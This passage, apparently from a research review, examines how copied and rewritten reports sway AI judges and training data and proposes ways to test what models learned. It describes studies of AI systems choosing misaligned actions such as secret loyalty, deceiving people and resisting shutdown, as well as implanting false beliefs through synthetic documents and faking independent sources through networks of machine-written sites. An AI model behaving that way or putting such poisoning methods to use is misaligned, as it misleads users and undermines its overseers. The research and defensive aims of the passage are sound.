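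A note labelling three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%, even though the note might have been wrong. If software wrongly labelled three independent replications of an alignment experiment this way, the judge could reject a well-supported result. A false note saying that three reprints were independent had no significant effect on any judge.

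A table of each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, worked about as well as the note for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 1% of the false claims. The table worked better than the note for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 49%, and Llama 3.2, which accepted 42%, but phi4 ignored both.

Warnings about faulty statistics have a similar cost. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In the key condition, one source disagreed with the rest and gave impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 observations. They measured that source's influence as:

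influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

A value of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the dissenting one. In one example, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the dissenter at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspiciously narrow, then estimated 52% to 55%, which is an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

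All six models caught this flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. In the discussions, however, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. A precise but wrong figure could similarly make a rewrite of a safety paper more influential.

Pradhan and Goley then told the models to check whether the statistics were consistent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the source's influence fell by 0.24 when its statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drops were 0.15 and 0.17. The researchers describe the overall result as blanket scepticism, which fits Sonnet's response, but Opus did distinguish to some extent between impossible and valid statistics.

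### Showing one report per copy cluster

Changing the evidence worked more consistently than adding a warning. The procedure that Metales and colleagues tested has four steps:

1. Put all the reports of a claim in order of date.
2. Compare each report with the earlier ones, using shared wording and then names and numbers. If it matches one, add it to that report's copy cluster. Otherwise, start a new cluster.
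3. Show the judge only the earliest report from each cluster, up to a limit of ten reports.
4. Ask again whenever a new report changes what the judge would see.

For AI safety writing, it makes sense to add a search for the original between the second and third steps, because the earliest page in the search results may already be a copy. For the finding in *Alignment Pretraining*, a search might return the paper, the ClawdBytes rewrite and the PulseAugur summary with its "3 sources". After these steps, the judge would see only the paper. The judge should also be able to answer that there is not yet enough independent evidence.

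#### Results in a simulation

The team first simulated 30 days of news in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies. About half of the true claims came from a single source. The simulated software missed 8% of the copies, the same rate as for edited reprints.

| Judge | False claims, all reports | False claims, one per cluster | True claims, all reports | True claims, one per cluster |
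|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies led every judge to accept fewer false claims and reduced acceptance of true ones by at most about 4 points. The gain was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since removing copies can't help a judge that already accepts a claim from the first report. Most judges were also poor at recognising true claims, whatever they read.

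Counting reports without a judge was much worse. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in all of the copied false claims and only a quarter of the true ones. Requiring two separate clusters still let in 57% of the copied false claims, because some copies were missed and counted as separate clusters.

#### Results on real articles

The team then inserted a sentence with a claim into each of 15,084 real news articles and ran the detection software on them. They used only the two small judges for this test.

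| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per cluster | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

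The result for reprints is partly circular, because the same software had found those groups. The result for rewrites doesn't have this problem, so it is the better guide. It depended on the test that compares names and numbers. Without that test, phi4 accepted 67% of the false claims, as before.

These gains may still be larger than a real search system would get. The rewrites came from only 20 original articles, which the team reused for many claims. The judges also read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim, so nothing else in the articles could affect their judgments.

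When copies were removed, Llama 3.2 accepted about 10 percentage points fewer of the true claims, a drop of almost a third. Repetition had led it to accept true claims as well as false ones. Removing the copies shows how poorly a model like this judges a claim from a single report.

#### Why coordinated sources get through

The procedure fails when two sources coordinate on a false claim and write about it separately. Neither text derives from the other, so there is no copy to remove. The software merged only 1% of the coordinated pairs, and the judges' decisions barely changed. A rule that required support from two clusters accepted 99% of these false claims.

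Someone who runs 200 machine-written sites could cheaply make one claim appear to have many independent sources by having a language model write each article from scratch and invent a different expert for each. To find the connection, a reader would then need to know who owns the sites, when the articles appeared and which errors they share.

Part of the difficulty in telling whether reports are independent is unavoidable. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove a condition for grouping texts by their true origin. If two reports would have exactly the same wording whether they were independent or coordinated, a program that reads only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

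### One record or several

After grouping the texts, software still needs a rule for presenting them to the model. Liu and colleagues tested this step on four small models, using claims with crowd-annotated evidence and questions with conflicting web pages. They took four 40-word passages, from either one source or four, and gave each model the same 160 words as one record or as four.

Splitting one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9.13 to 31.79 points. Missing a copy can therefore distort a judgment about as much as wrongly merging a replication.

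The extra records also added headers and identifiers. When the team held the headers, identifiers and total length constant, the effects shrank to between 0.63 and 13.33 points, though they were still in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons. Much of the original effect may therefore come from formatting, which a developer can control.

The direction of the effect was less consistent for texts written to look different. In a test with fictional products, the team wrote four records in different genres, all stating the same three facts. Presenting these as separate records increased their influence on three models by 9.66 to 27.44 points but lowered it by 4.44 points on Mistral 7B. The order of the evidence could matter more than the grouping. Merging four independent sources lowered their influence on Qwen3 8B by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse order. Tests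 of search systems that use this method should run both orders and report them separately.

#### What a cluster should contain

Liu and colleagues also describe mathematically how grouping should work. They treat the total evidence as a sum over clusters:

E = Σ a(C)

C is the set of distinct passages in a cluster. a(C) is the cluster's contribution to E, and its absolute value is at most B. An exact copy placed in the right cluster adds no new passage, so E stays the same. If the software misses the copy and starts a new cluster for it, E can change by up to B.

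Two groupings with the same number of clusters can give different results because they combine different facts. For example, four passages could form the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or {1, 3} and {2, 4}. If each cluster in the first grouping contributes +B and each cluster in the second contributes −B, the totals are 2B and −2B.

This approach keeps every distinct passage in a cluster, whereas the procedure tested by Metales and colleagues keeps only the earliest report. For AI safety writing, keeping only the earliest report would lose the authors' later revisions, while keeping every passage would include details invented in bad rewrites. A reasonable compromise is to combine the versions the original authors published and leave out passages found only in other people's copies.

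Clusters should also depend on the claim. Two articles may take the same figure from the 2022 survey of AI researchers, but each may also include its own interview about another subject. They count as one source for the figure and as two for anything that both interviews support.

### Tests on newer models

Most of these results come from small or old models. The 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* date from 2024 and early 2025. The judges in the news study are from the same period or slightly later, and the models in the record-grouping study have at most about 14 billion parameters.

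The most recent test is *What Counts as Evidence?* by Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), which covers 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol. They wrote fictional scenarios that state who observed an event and who only passed the information on. They then made three changes in turn: repeating a report, having another person pass on the same evidence, and giving that person's report separate evidence. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected how often a model chose the answer that the reports supported.

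| Model | Repeated report | Another person, same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |

All four models responded most strongly to separate evidence, a clear improvement on the small judges. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave noticeable weight to repetition. GPT-6 Sol moved away from the repeated claim, perhaps because the repetition looked suspicious.

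The scenarios stated where each report came from, which made the task easier than reading the web, where a rewrite can omit its source. The results also depended on the setup. In another part of the benchmark, which also varied the sources' track records, independent evidence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

A model can know which source is better and still make little use of that knowledge. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better track record at least 99% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues swapped the two sources' records, the models' choices changed by at most 4 points.

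How the facts were presented could change this. For Qwen3.5 27B, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. The same changes had little effect on a smaller Qwen model. Search systems that pass provenance to a model may therefore also need to include instructions for using it, and developers would have to test this for each model.

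### When the model chooses what to read

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the evidence. A chatbot that searches the web also selects which pages to open and when to stop. Copies can then do further harm if the chatbot uses up its reading on them and stops before it reaches a source that contradicts them.

*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fictional claims and networks of linked evidence. A model could take six steps through a network before giving its verdict. In one condition, the network had a supporting study and an opposing study, with one route to each. In another, it had the same two studies but five routes to the supporting one. The correct verdict was "mixed" in both conditions.

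With the extra routes, all four models spent more of their steps on evidence they had already seen. The share of available sources that GPT-5-mini found fell by 31 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 62 points, presumably because it often stopped before reaching the opposing study. Two of the Qwen models gave more correct verdicts, although the smallest one improved partly because more of its answers were in a valid format.

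GPT-5-mini handled repetition much better when it didn't have to search. It was 4.5 points less confident when given five routes to one supporting study than when given one route. Replacing the five routes with five separate studies raised its confidence by 8 points. A model can therefore pass a test with prepared evidence and still do badly when it has to find the evidence itself.

Wang and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen3 4B. Its accuracy was 42.5% with labels identifying each source and 42.1% with an added instruction to count distinct sources. Merging the routes that led to the same evidence raised accuracy to 83.3%. Training the model to avoid repetition raised it to 87.1%, but the trained model found only 80% of the available sources, compared with 96% after merging.

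Neither remedy helped on real scientific claims. The trained model was 3.6 points less accurate than the untrained one with source labels, and merging was about 17 points less accurate. Each of these tests had only one source document, so there were no further sources to find. Still, the drop from merging is a reason to test it on ordinary questions before using it everywhere.

The risk extends to deployed chatbots. Schuster and colleagues connect their results to a report by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, that propaganda from a Moscow-based network had reached Western AI tools. Anyone checking a chatbot's answers about AI safety should therefore check its citations as well as its facts. For each answer, they can open every linked page, group the pages into copy clusters and note whether the original is among them.

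## Testing what a model has learned about alignment debates and their authors

A chatbot that answers without searching relies on what it learned in training and gives no links to check, so researchers have to question it to find out what it learned from copies. Experiments that train models on false claims show how repetition can affect what they learn, and tests of authorship show how well models can identify who wrote what.

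### What repetition does during training

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-known facts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The texts came in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and the researchers varied the share that gave the false version.

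| Share of texts with the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract says that models preferred the false version "over 55%" of the time when 50% to 100% of the texts were false. With equal numbers of true and false texts, they preferred it only about a third of the time, probably because they already knew the facts. Anyone who copies only the abstract will therefore overstate the effect of an even mix.

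The models rarely became less certain as false answers replaced correct ones, and the share of unclear answers stayed between about 25% and 35%. A model tended to keep its answer for a long stretch of training and then switch suddenly. When all the texts were false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The paper puts this at around 100,000 tokens, but the batch size in its appendix gives about a million.

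The percentages come from an extreme case, because the training texts covered only the 52 facts. In a real corpus, texts about any one alignment paper would be a tiny fraction of the total. The training also made the models much worse at a test of common sense, and late in training their explanations for false answers broke down into repeated fragments.

#### Facts implanted through synthetic documents

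Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, papers and textbook passages that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train another model on them. The team implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

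The researchers tested whether the model would do more than repeat the false claims it was trained on. After training it on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven. They also had a second model argue against each claim over four turns, and they compared the model's internal representations of the claims with those of true statements. Most of the claims held up well, except those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity. Telling the model that it had just learned something false barely changed its answers. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

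False claims about who said what in an alignment debate should be among the easier ones to implant in a model, though nobody has tried it. Such claims are usually plausible, and most models have learned little that contradicts them.

An appendix to the paper has three results that bear directly on copies:

- **Names:** The team rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, to cite believable invented ones, or to cite nobody. The model learned the claim equally well each time. This is the closest existing test of what happens when copies lose their provenance.
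- **Variety:** Paraphrases of one description taught the model to answer direct questions about as well as varied documents did. Varied documents worked much better when the model had to apply the claim to something else.
- **Quantity:** The claims usually took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked as well as using new ones.

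Few alignment papers have thousands of copies. But these thresholds come from training an already pretrained assistant, so they may not apply to a claim that appears a few dozen times in a pretraining corpus.

The result on names seems to conflict with the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, where a model learned somewhat more from statements with a tag that had earlier marked accurate ones. This may be because their tags consistently matched the accuracy of statements in the training data. The names that Slocum and colleagues inserted had no such link to accuracy, so training gave the model no basis for treating them as a sign of it.

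A successor, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), describes a single round of training that makes a model treat any claim in a marked part of the prompt more like something it had learned. On some tests, this worked nearly as well as training the model separately on each claim, but on others it fell short. A warning in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies to all this work. Training a model on synthetic documents doesn't guarantee that it believes the claims in them, because it may be playing a role or may answer differently in another context. A single direct question can't rule out either possibility.

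#### Learning every copy or learning once

Metales and colleagues found much less effect from repetition. They continued training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the simulated news described earlier, which included ten copies of each false claim. The model absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it learned from every report, and 83% when it learned each claim only the first time it appeared. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.1.

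Several differences from the study by Churina and colleagues could explain this:

- **Competition:** Churina and colleagues trained on true and false versions of the same fact, so more false texts meant proportionally fewer true ones. In the news stream, nothing contradicted the claims about invented people.
- **What "once" means:** The student trained on 128 examples for each group of 16 new reports and 32 older claims. If it drew on them evenly, it saw each new claim two or three times straight away, and could see it again later as an older claim.
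- **Length of the text:** The student learned from single sentences, and the training concentrated on the last few words, such as the city where someone was born. In the other study, the fact could be in the middle of a paragraph.
- **Scoring:** A claim counted as absorbed once it was the student's top prediction. Further copies could have strengthened the prediction without changing the score.

No experiment has distinguished between these explanations. Together they suggest that extra copies matter most when texts disagree, or when a claim would otherwise appear too rarely for a model to learn it. If a rewrite credits a finding to the wrong team, it contradicts the original, and the number of copies could determine which name the model learns. If every text about an obscure post has the same error, a few copies may be enough for the model to learn it.

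Repetition also affected the student indirectly, through the judge that selected which claims the student would learn. The next table gives the share of false claims about invented people that the student learned when phi4 was the judge and the claims appeared in real news articles.

| How the false claim spread | Judge read all reports | Judge read one per copy cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 82% | 16% |
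| Rewrites | 93% | 26% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 93% | 50% |

Developers who use a model to select training data could have the same problem, because copies can get a claim into the corpus even if they have little effect after that.

### The claim, the author, the confidence and the change of mind

A model can learn what was said in an alignment debate, who said it, how sure they were, and whether they later changed their mind. If a test covers only what was said, a model can score well without knowing any of the rest.

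A model trained on copies without provenance could learn a finding without learning who made it or how confident they were. In the earlier example of a cluster with one original, two reprints and ten rewrites, if the rewrites omit the authors, a model that trains on all 13 texts gets 13 chances to learn the finding and three to learn who made it. If the rewrites also drop the hedges, the model gets only three chances to learn how confident the authors were.

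This is an inference, and the experiment on names by Slocum and colleagues supports half of it, because the model learned claims from unsigned documents as well as from signed ones. The researchers did not test whether the model could identify who had made the claims.

Authors' changes of mind are probably the hardest thing for a model to learn, because a correction comes later and usually has fewer copies than the original claim. For example, a model trained on the podcast edition of the *Alignment Pretraining* post could state a result accurately and credit the right people, but wrongly present it as their current view when they have since withdrawn it.

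A model may recognise who wrote an unsigned reprint if the reprint keeps the original wording. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) describes tests in which models read a single text, name its author and list the observations behind their answer.

Style could also affect whether a model treats a claim as true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn features shared by truthful writers and use them to separate true statements from false ones. If so, rewriting a false claim in the style of a reliable source could make a model more likely to treat it as true. The paper's experiments covered general facts and arithmetic, so applying the idea to alignment writing is also an extrapolation.

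### How well models remember who wrote what

No published test appears to cover what models say about AI safety researchers. The nearest evidence is about authors of scientific papers and of well-known quotations.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight scientific fields and asked for the authors. They scored each answer with:

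error = (invented names + missed names) / (correct names + invented names + missed names)

*Alignment Pretraining* has six authors. If a model lists five names and only three are right, two names are wrong and three authors are missing. Its error is those five mistakes divided by the eight different names in the two lists combined, or about 0.63.

For papers with at most two citations, the average error was above 0.98 for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of a paper's citations lowered the odds of an error by about a third. The researchers used citations to estimate how often a paper appears in training data, and they found that highly cited papers do appear more often in two open corpora.

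Forum posts rarely receive formal citations, so a test of AI safety writing needs another measure of how well known a post is, such as the number of pages that mention its title. The paper also covers only work published up to 2019 and models that developers have since replaced. Current models may do better, but the gap between famous and obscure papers will probably remain.

#### Recognising a name without recalling it

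A model that can't name a paper's author may still have learned something about who wrote it. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o four possible author lists for each paper, it did far better than when it had to name an author unaided. Even for the least cited papers, it answered about 84% of the questions correctly, or 79% after correction for guessing. Accuracy fell when the wrong lists included someone who had worked with the first author, but it stayed well above chance.

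An author's position in the list matters too. When GPT-4o got at least one author right, it missed the first author in 42% of cases and the tenth in 71%. It also tended to add wrong names to short lists. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

#### Leaving the author out

A model can also leave out an author it can identify when asked directly. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on quotations from people of varying fame. When they asked who had written a quotation, GPT-5.1 was right 26.7% of the time on one of their two datasets, about as often as any model they tested. When they asked only for the context in which someone wrote it, GPT-5.1 named the right person 13.0% of the time, and it often named nobody.

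Search would not fully solve this. The researchers repeated the second question with the correct author's name in the prompt. GPT-5.1 still failed to name the author in about 4% of cases on that dataset, and Llama 4 Maverick failed in 15% to 26%, depending on the group of authors.

Those groups differed by race and gender. The researchers had matched them for fame, but GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were still about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group. A test that compares AI safety authors with many unsigned copies to those with few should therefore match the two groups for fame, race and gender. Otherwise a difference in accuracy might not be due to copying.

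#### Kevin Roose and the chatbots

The best-known case of repeated coverage involving a named person is Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*. In February 2023 he talked for two hours with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Roose recalls in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that Sydney tried to break up his marriage. Many other publications wrote about the conversation.

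Later, other chatbots sometimes responded to Roose's name or work with hostility. In his article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), quoted by Longreads, Roose explains that the systems had "learned to associate my name with the demise of a prominent chatbot". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told him for the article that text a model memorises from the internet becomes a lasting part of the model.

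Roose's explanation is plausible, but the case doesn't prove it. Nobody compared him with a similar journalist who had received less coverage, and a chatbot with search could have read the articles while answering. Because the case is more about tone than false statements, a test of what a model has learned about AI safety researchers should record how it describes them as well as whether its facts are right.

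### A test procedure

1. Choose works and people. Include works with many known copies and similar works with few, matched for age and prominence.
2. Write the answer key from the originals before questioning any model. For each item, record the claim, the authors, the hedges in their own words, the date and version, and any later change. For a person's position, use only what that person wrote or said.
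3. Write separate questions about the claim, the author, the confidence and any change of mind.
4. Add versions of the questions with the wrong names in them.
5. Reword every question several times.
6. Run the questions without search, with search, and with the original text in the prompt.
7. Allow "unknown" as an answer, and include some questions for which it is the right one.

Two people should prepare the answer key independently and drop any items they can't agree on. They should also note when each model's training data ends, since a model can't have learned about a revision that came later.

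Mistakes in known copies are a good basis for test questions, because a model that repeats a mistake may have learned it from those copies. The examples below use the two cases traced earlier.

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer that suggests a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Alignment Pretraining*? | Tice, Radmard and four co-authors | An unnamed team |
| How often did the model trained on ordinary web text choose the misaligned action? | 45% (41% in the December post) | 27% |
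| What did the misaligned models do? | Picked one of two written options | Deceived people and resisted shutdown |
| Do the authors still think that further harmless training undid much of the benefit of post-training? | No, they withdrew this result | Yes |
| What did 48% of respondents say in the 2022 survey of AI researchers? | At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | At least a 10% chance of human extinction |

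One such answer is weak evidence, since models also make these mistakes on their own. The 27% figure, for example, appears in the revised paper as the result for a different model. Several errors from the same copy would be stronger evidence.

#### Swapped names

A model that tends to agree will say "yes" when asked whether Tice and colleagues reported a finding, even if it doesn't know who did, so the tester should ask the same question with another team's name. If the model agrees 80% of the time with the right name and 65% with the wrong one, only the 15-point difference is evidence that it knows who reported the finding. The other team should be about as well known as the real one and work on similar subjects. The hardest version of the test uses the name of a real collaborator.

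*Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of bias in peer review, gave GPT-4o-mini the same manuscript under every combination of 40 invented author names, four institutions and ten fields. Each combination was run 50 times, for 80,000 responses to each prompt. Since nothing else in the text changed, the researchers could attribute differences in the reviews to the names and affiliations. The same design can show whether a model judges an argument about AI risk differently when it carries a famous researcher's name.

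#### Reworded questions and challenges

Churina and colleagues used ten formats for each question, including a direct question, a sentence to complete, a negated true-or-false statement and a request for one word. An answer that appears in only one format is probably caused by the wording. An indirect request, such as "Summarise the debate about this finding", also helps, because it shows whether the model mentions the author without being asked.

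To test how firmly a model holds an answer, the tester can say that the answer may be wrong and ask the model to reconsider, using the same words after correct and incorrect answers. A model that changes correct and incorrect answers equally often is responding to the pressure.

With an open model, testers can also read the probabilities of two answers directly. Churina and colleagues calculated:

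preference = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

If a model gives the right author's name a probability of 0.06 and the wrong author's name 0.02, the log of their ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative value means the wrong name has the higher probability. This measure can reveal a shift toward the wrong name before the model's answers change. But a name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which tends to be lower for long names, so the two names should have about the same number of tokens.

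#### With and without search

Comparing the three runs helps locate the source of an error. If a model is wrong without search but right when given the original, the error is in what it learned or could recall. If it is right with the original but wrong with search, the search probably led it to poor sources. If it is wrong even with the original, better training data may not help.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* sent most of its questions through an API, a direct connection for software, because chat apps can add information about the account holder to the prompt. That information could give away an answer in these tests too, since the tester may be one of the researchers in the answer key.

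For the other two runs, the tester can use an instruction from *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which ends every prompt by asking the model to add a line that begins "RELIED ON" and names any supplied information its answer depends on. A model can be wrong about what it relied on, so the tester should remove the named page and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the page.

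#### Scoring "unknown"

Zhong and colleagues did not let their models decline to answer, which they list as a limitation. With that option, the models might have answered "unknown" in some of the cases where they invented an author.

Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while another gets 60 right and 10 wrong and answers "unknown" to 30. The first has learned more of the answers or guesses better, but the second is right 86% of the time when it gives an answer, compared with 70% for the first. Someone who wants to avoid false statements about real people may prefer the second. Reporting the right, wrong and "unknown" counts lets readers decide. Answers that describe the finding without naming anyone need a separate category, because they are neither wrong nor equivalent to "unknown".

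Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. With four options, random guessing gets about 25% right, so a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%.

### How many questions are enough

For a score of p on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 9 percentage points. The model's true rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. A margin of 5 points would take about 320 questions, and one of 3 points about 900.

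Rewording a question doesn't produce an independent one. Asking 100 questions in ten wordings each gives 1,000 answers, but a model that hasn't learned about an author will usually get all ten wordings of a question about that author wrong. The simplest solution is to average the scores across each question's wordings and treat the average as one result.

Answers to questions about the same paper are also correlated. Suppose the 100 questions cover 20 papers, with five on each, and the correlation between answers about the same paper is 0.3. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and the margin of error rises from 9 points to about 13. Adding papers therefore reduces the margin more than adding questions about the same ones.

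Comparisons of a model with and without search work best when both runs use the same questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 right without search and 70 with it. If the runs used different questions, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 13 points, too wide to show an improvement. With the same questions, the tester can count the answers that changed. If search corrected 14 wrong answers and made four right answers wrong, the margin of error is about 8 points, and the improvement is probably real.

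### Tracing an answer to training documents

A test can show that a model names the wrong author, but not which text the model learned the error from. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces the FakeWiki benchmark to measure how well software can find the source of an answer. It has 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and events. The researchers trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants of them. They then asked each model questions and used several methods to rank the documents that might support its answers.

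Some variants were paraphrases with the same facts. Others, which the paper calls anti-documents, kept the topic and most of the wording but removed or changed the fact needed for the answer. Software that looks only for similar text will tend to rank anti-documents too high.

The best method used a scoring model trained on examples of correct and incorrect sources. It put a correct document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. An investigator who read all ten documents would still miss the source in almost half of cases, even with a complete list of candidates.

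The benchmark also doesn't measure whether software can tell an original from a rewrite, because it counts a paraphrase containing the same fact as a correct source. Researchers could test this by adapting anti-documents. They could make copies that keep the finding and delete only the author's name, then ask the model who made the finding. Only documents that still name the author would count as correct sources.

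Matlin and colleagues distinguish documents that support an output from documents that contributed to it during training. They cite earlier work in which some of the most influential training examples did not state the fact in question. A high rank for the lavx.hu page would show that it contains the 27% figure, but only a retraining comparison like the one described earlier could show that the page caused the error.

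Applying any of this to a commercial chatbot would need the developer's help, because the scoring model uses a full list of candidate documents and, for some models, their internal states, which outsiders normally can't see. Without that access, the most practical evidence is a distinctive error that the chatbot repeats across many wordings of a prompt and that occurs in only one group of copies.

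## Whether repeated stories of misaligned AI change how a model behaves

Copies could affect how a model behaves as well as the facts it can reproduce. Much of the text about AI describes systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. When a developer tells a model trained on such text that it is an AI assistant, the model may predict that an AI would behave badly, and then behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

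Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in March 2025 in the essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Turner called for experiments to measure the effect and for AI developers to act quickly if it proved real. Turner does not ask people to stop writing about AI risk, and explains in a disclaimer added at a reader's request that self-censorship would hardly matter among the trillions of other tokens in a training corpus. Turner describes the effect as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

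Copying matters to the hypothesis because it can turn one alarming essay into many documents. However, it raises the share of text about dangerous AI only if people copy that text more than other text about AI. Suppose a corpus has 60 documents that show AI as dangerous and 40 that show it as helpful. Adding ten copies of every document would leave the first group at 60% of the corpus, while adding ten copies of only that group's documents would raise its share to 94%. No published study appears to measure which kind of AI writing people copy more.

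### How Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis

*Alignment Pretraining*, the paper traced earlier, is the first controlled test of this idea in pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, at a cost of about $35,000 each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining then used 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with the test format. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

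| Model | Web text | Added synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Unfiltered | None |
| Filtered | Most text about AI removed | None |
| Misalignment | Unfiltered | 5.5 billion tokens about AI systems that choose misaligned actions |
| Alignment | Unfiltered | 5.5 billion tokens about AI systems that choose aligned actions |

The synthetic text made up about 1% of both pretraining and midtraining.

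Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 two-option questions from AI safety texts. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers asked the models every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from essays, blog posts and podcasts, including *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. For each one, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the misaligned action, and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. The models wrote them as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team generated no documents for them so that it could test whether an effect spreads beyond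 the scenarios in the synthetic text.

The documents about one scenario resemble a large cluster of rewrites because they tell much the same story, with the same ending, in different words. But they started from a test question instead of a published text, which is where a real copy cluster starts. The team also added 2,671 clusters at once, or about 7.4 million misalignment documents, and did not vary cluster size on its own. The experiment therefore can't show what ten or a hundred extra copies of one paper would do.

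### What the added text did

The next table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. "Matched" questions are those with synthetic documents. The post-training figures are for prompts that did not tell the model to be helpful or harmless.

| Training data | Matched, before | Withheld, before | Matched, after | Withheld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
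| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misalignment text in a final billion tokens | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Alignment text throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Including the misalignment text throughout training raised the rate by 6 points on the matched questions and had no effect on the withheld ones. Even the 6-point increase is hard to interpret, because a score of 51% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing and could mean that the model had no preference. The researchers' error margins also cover only differences in prompt wording, not variation between training runs.

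After post-training, this model was less misaligned than the baseline, including on the withheld questions. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly, which would fit earlier work on toxic text.

#### Harm from text added late

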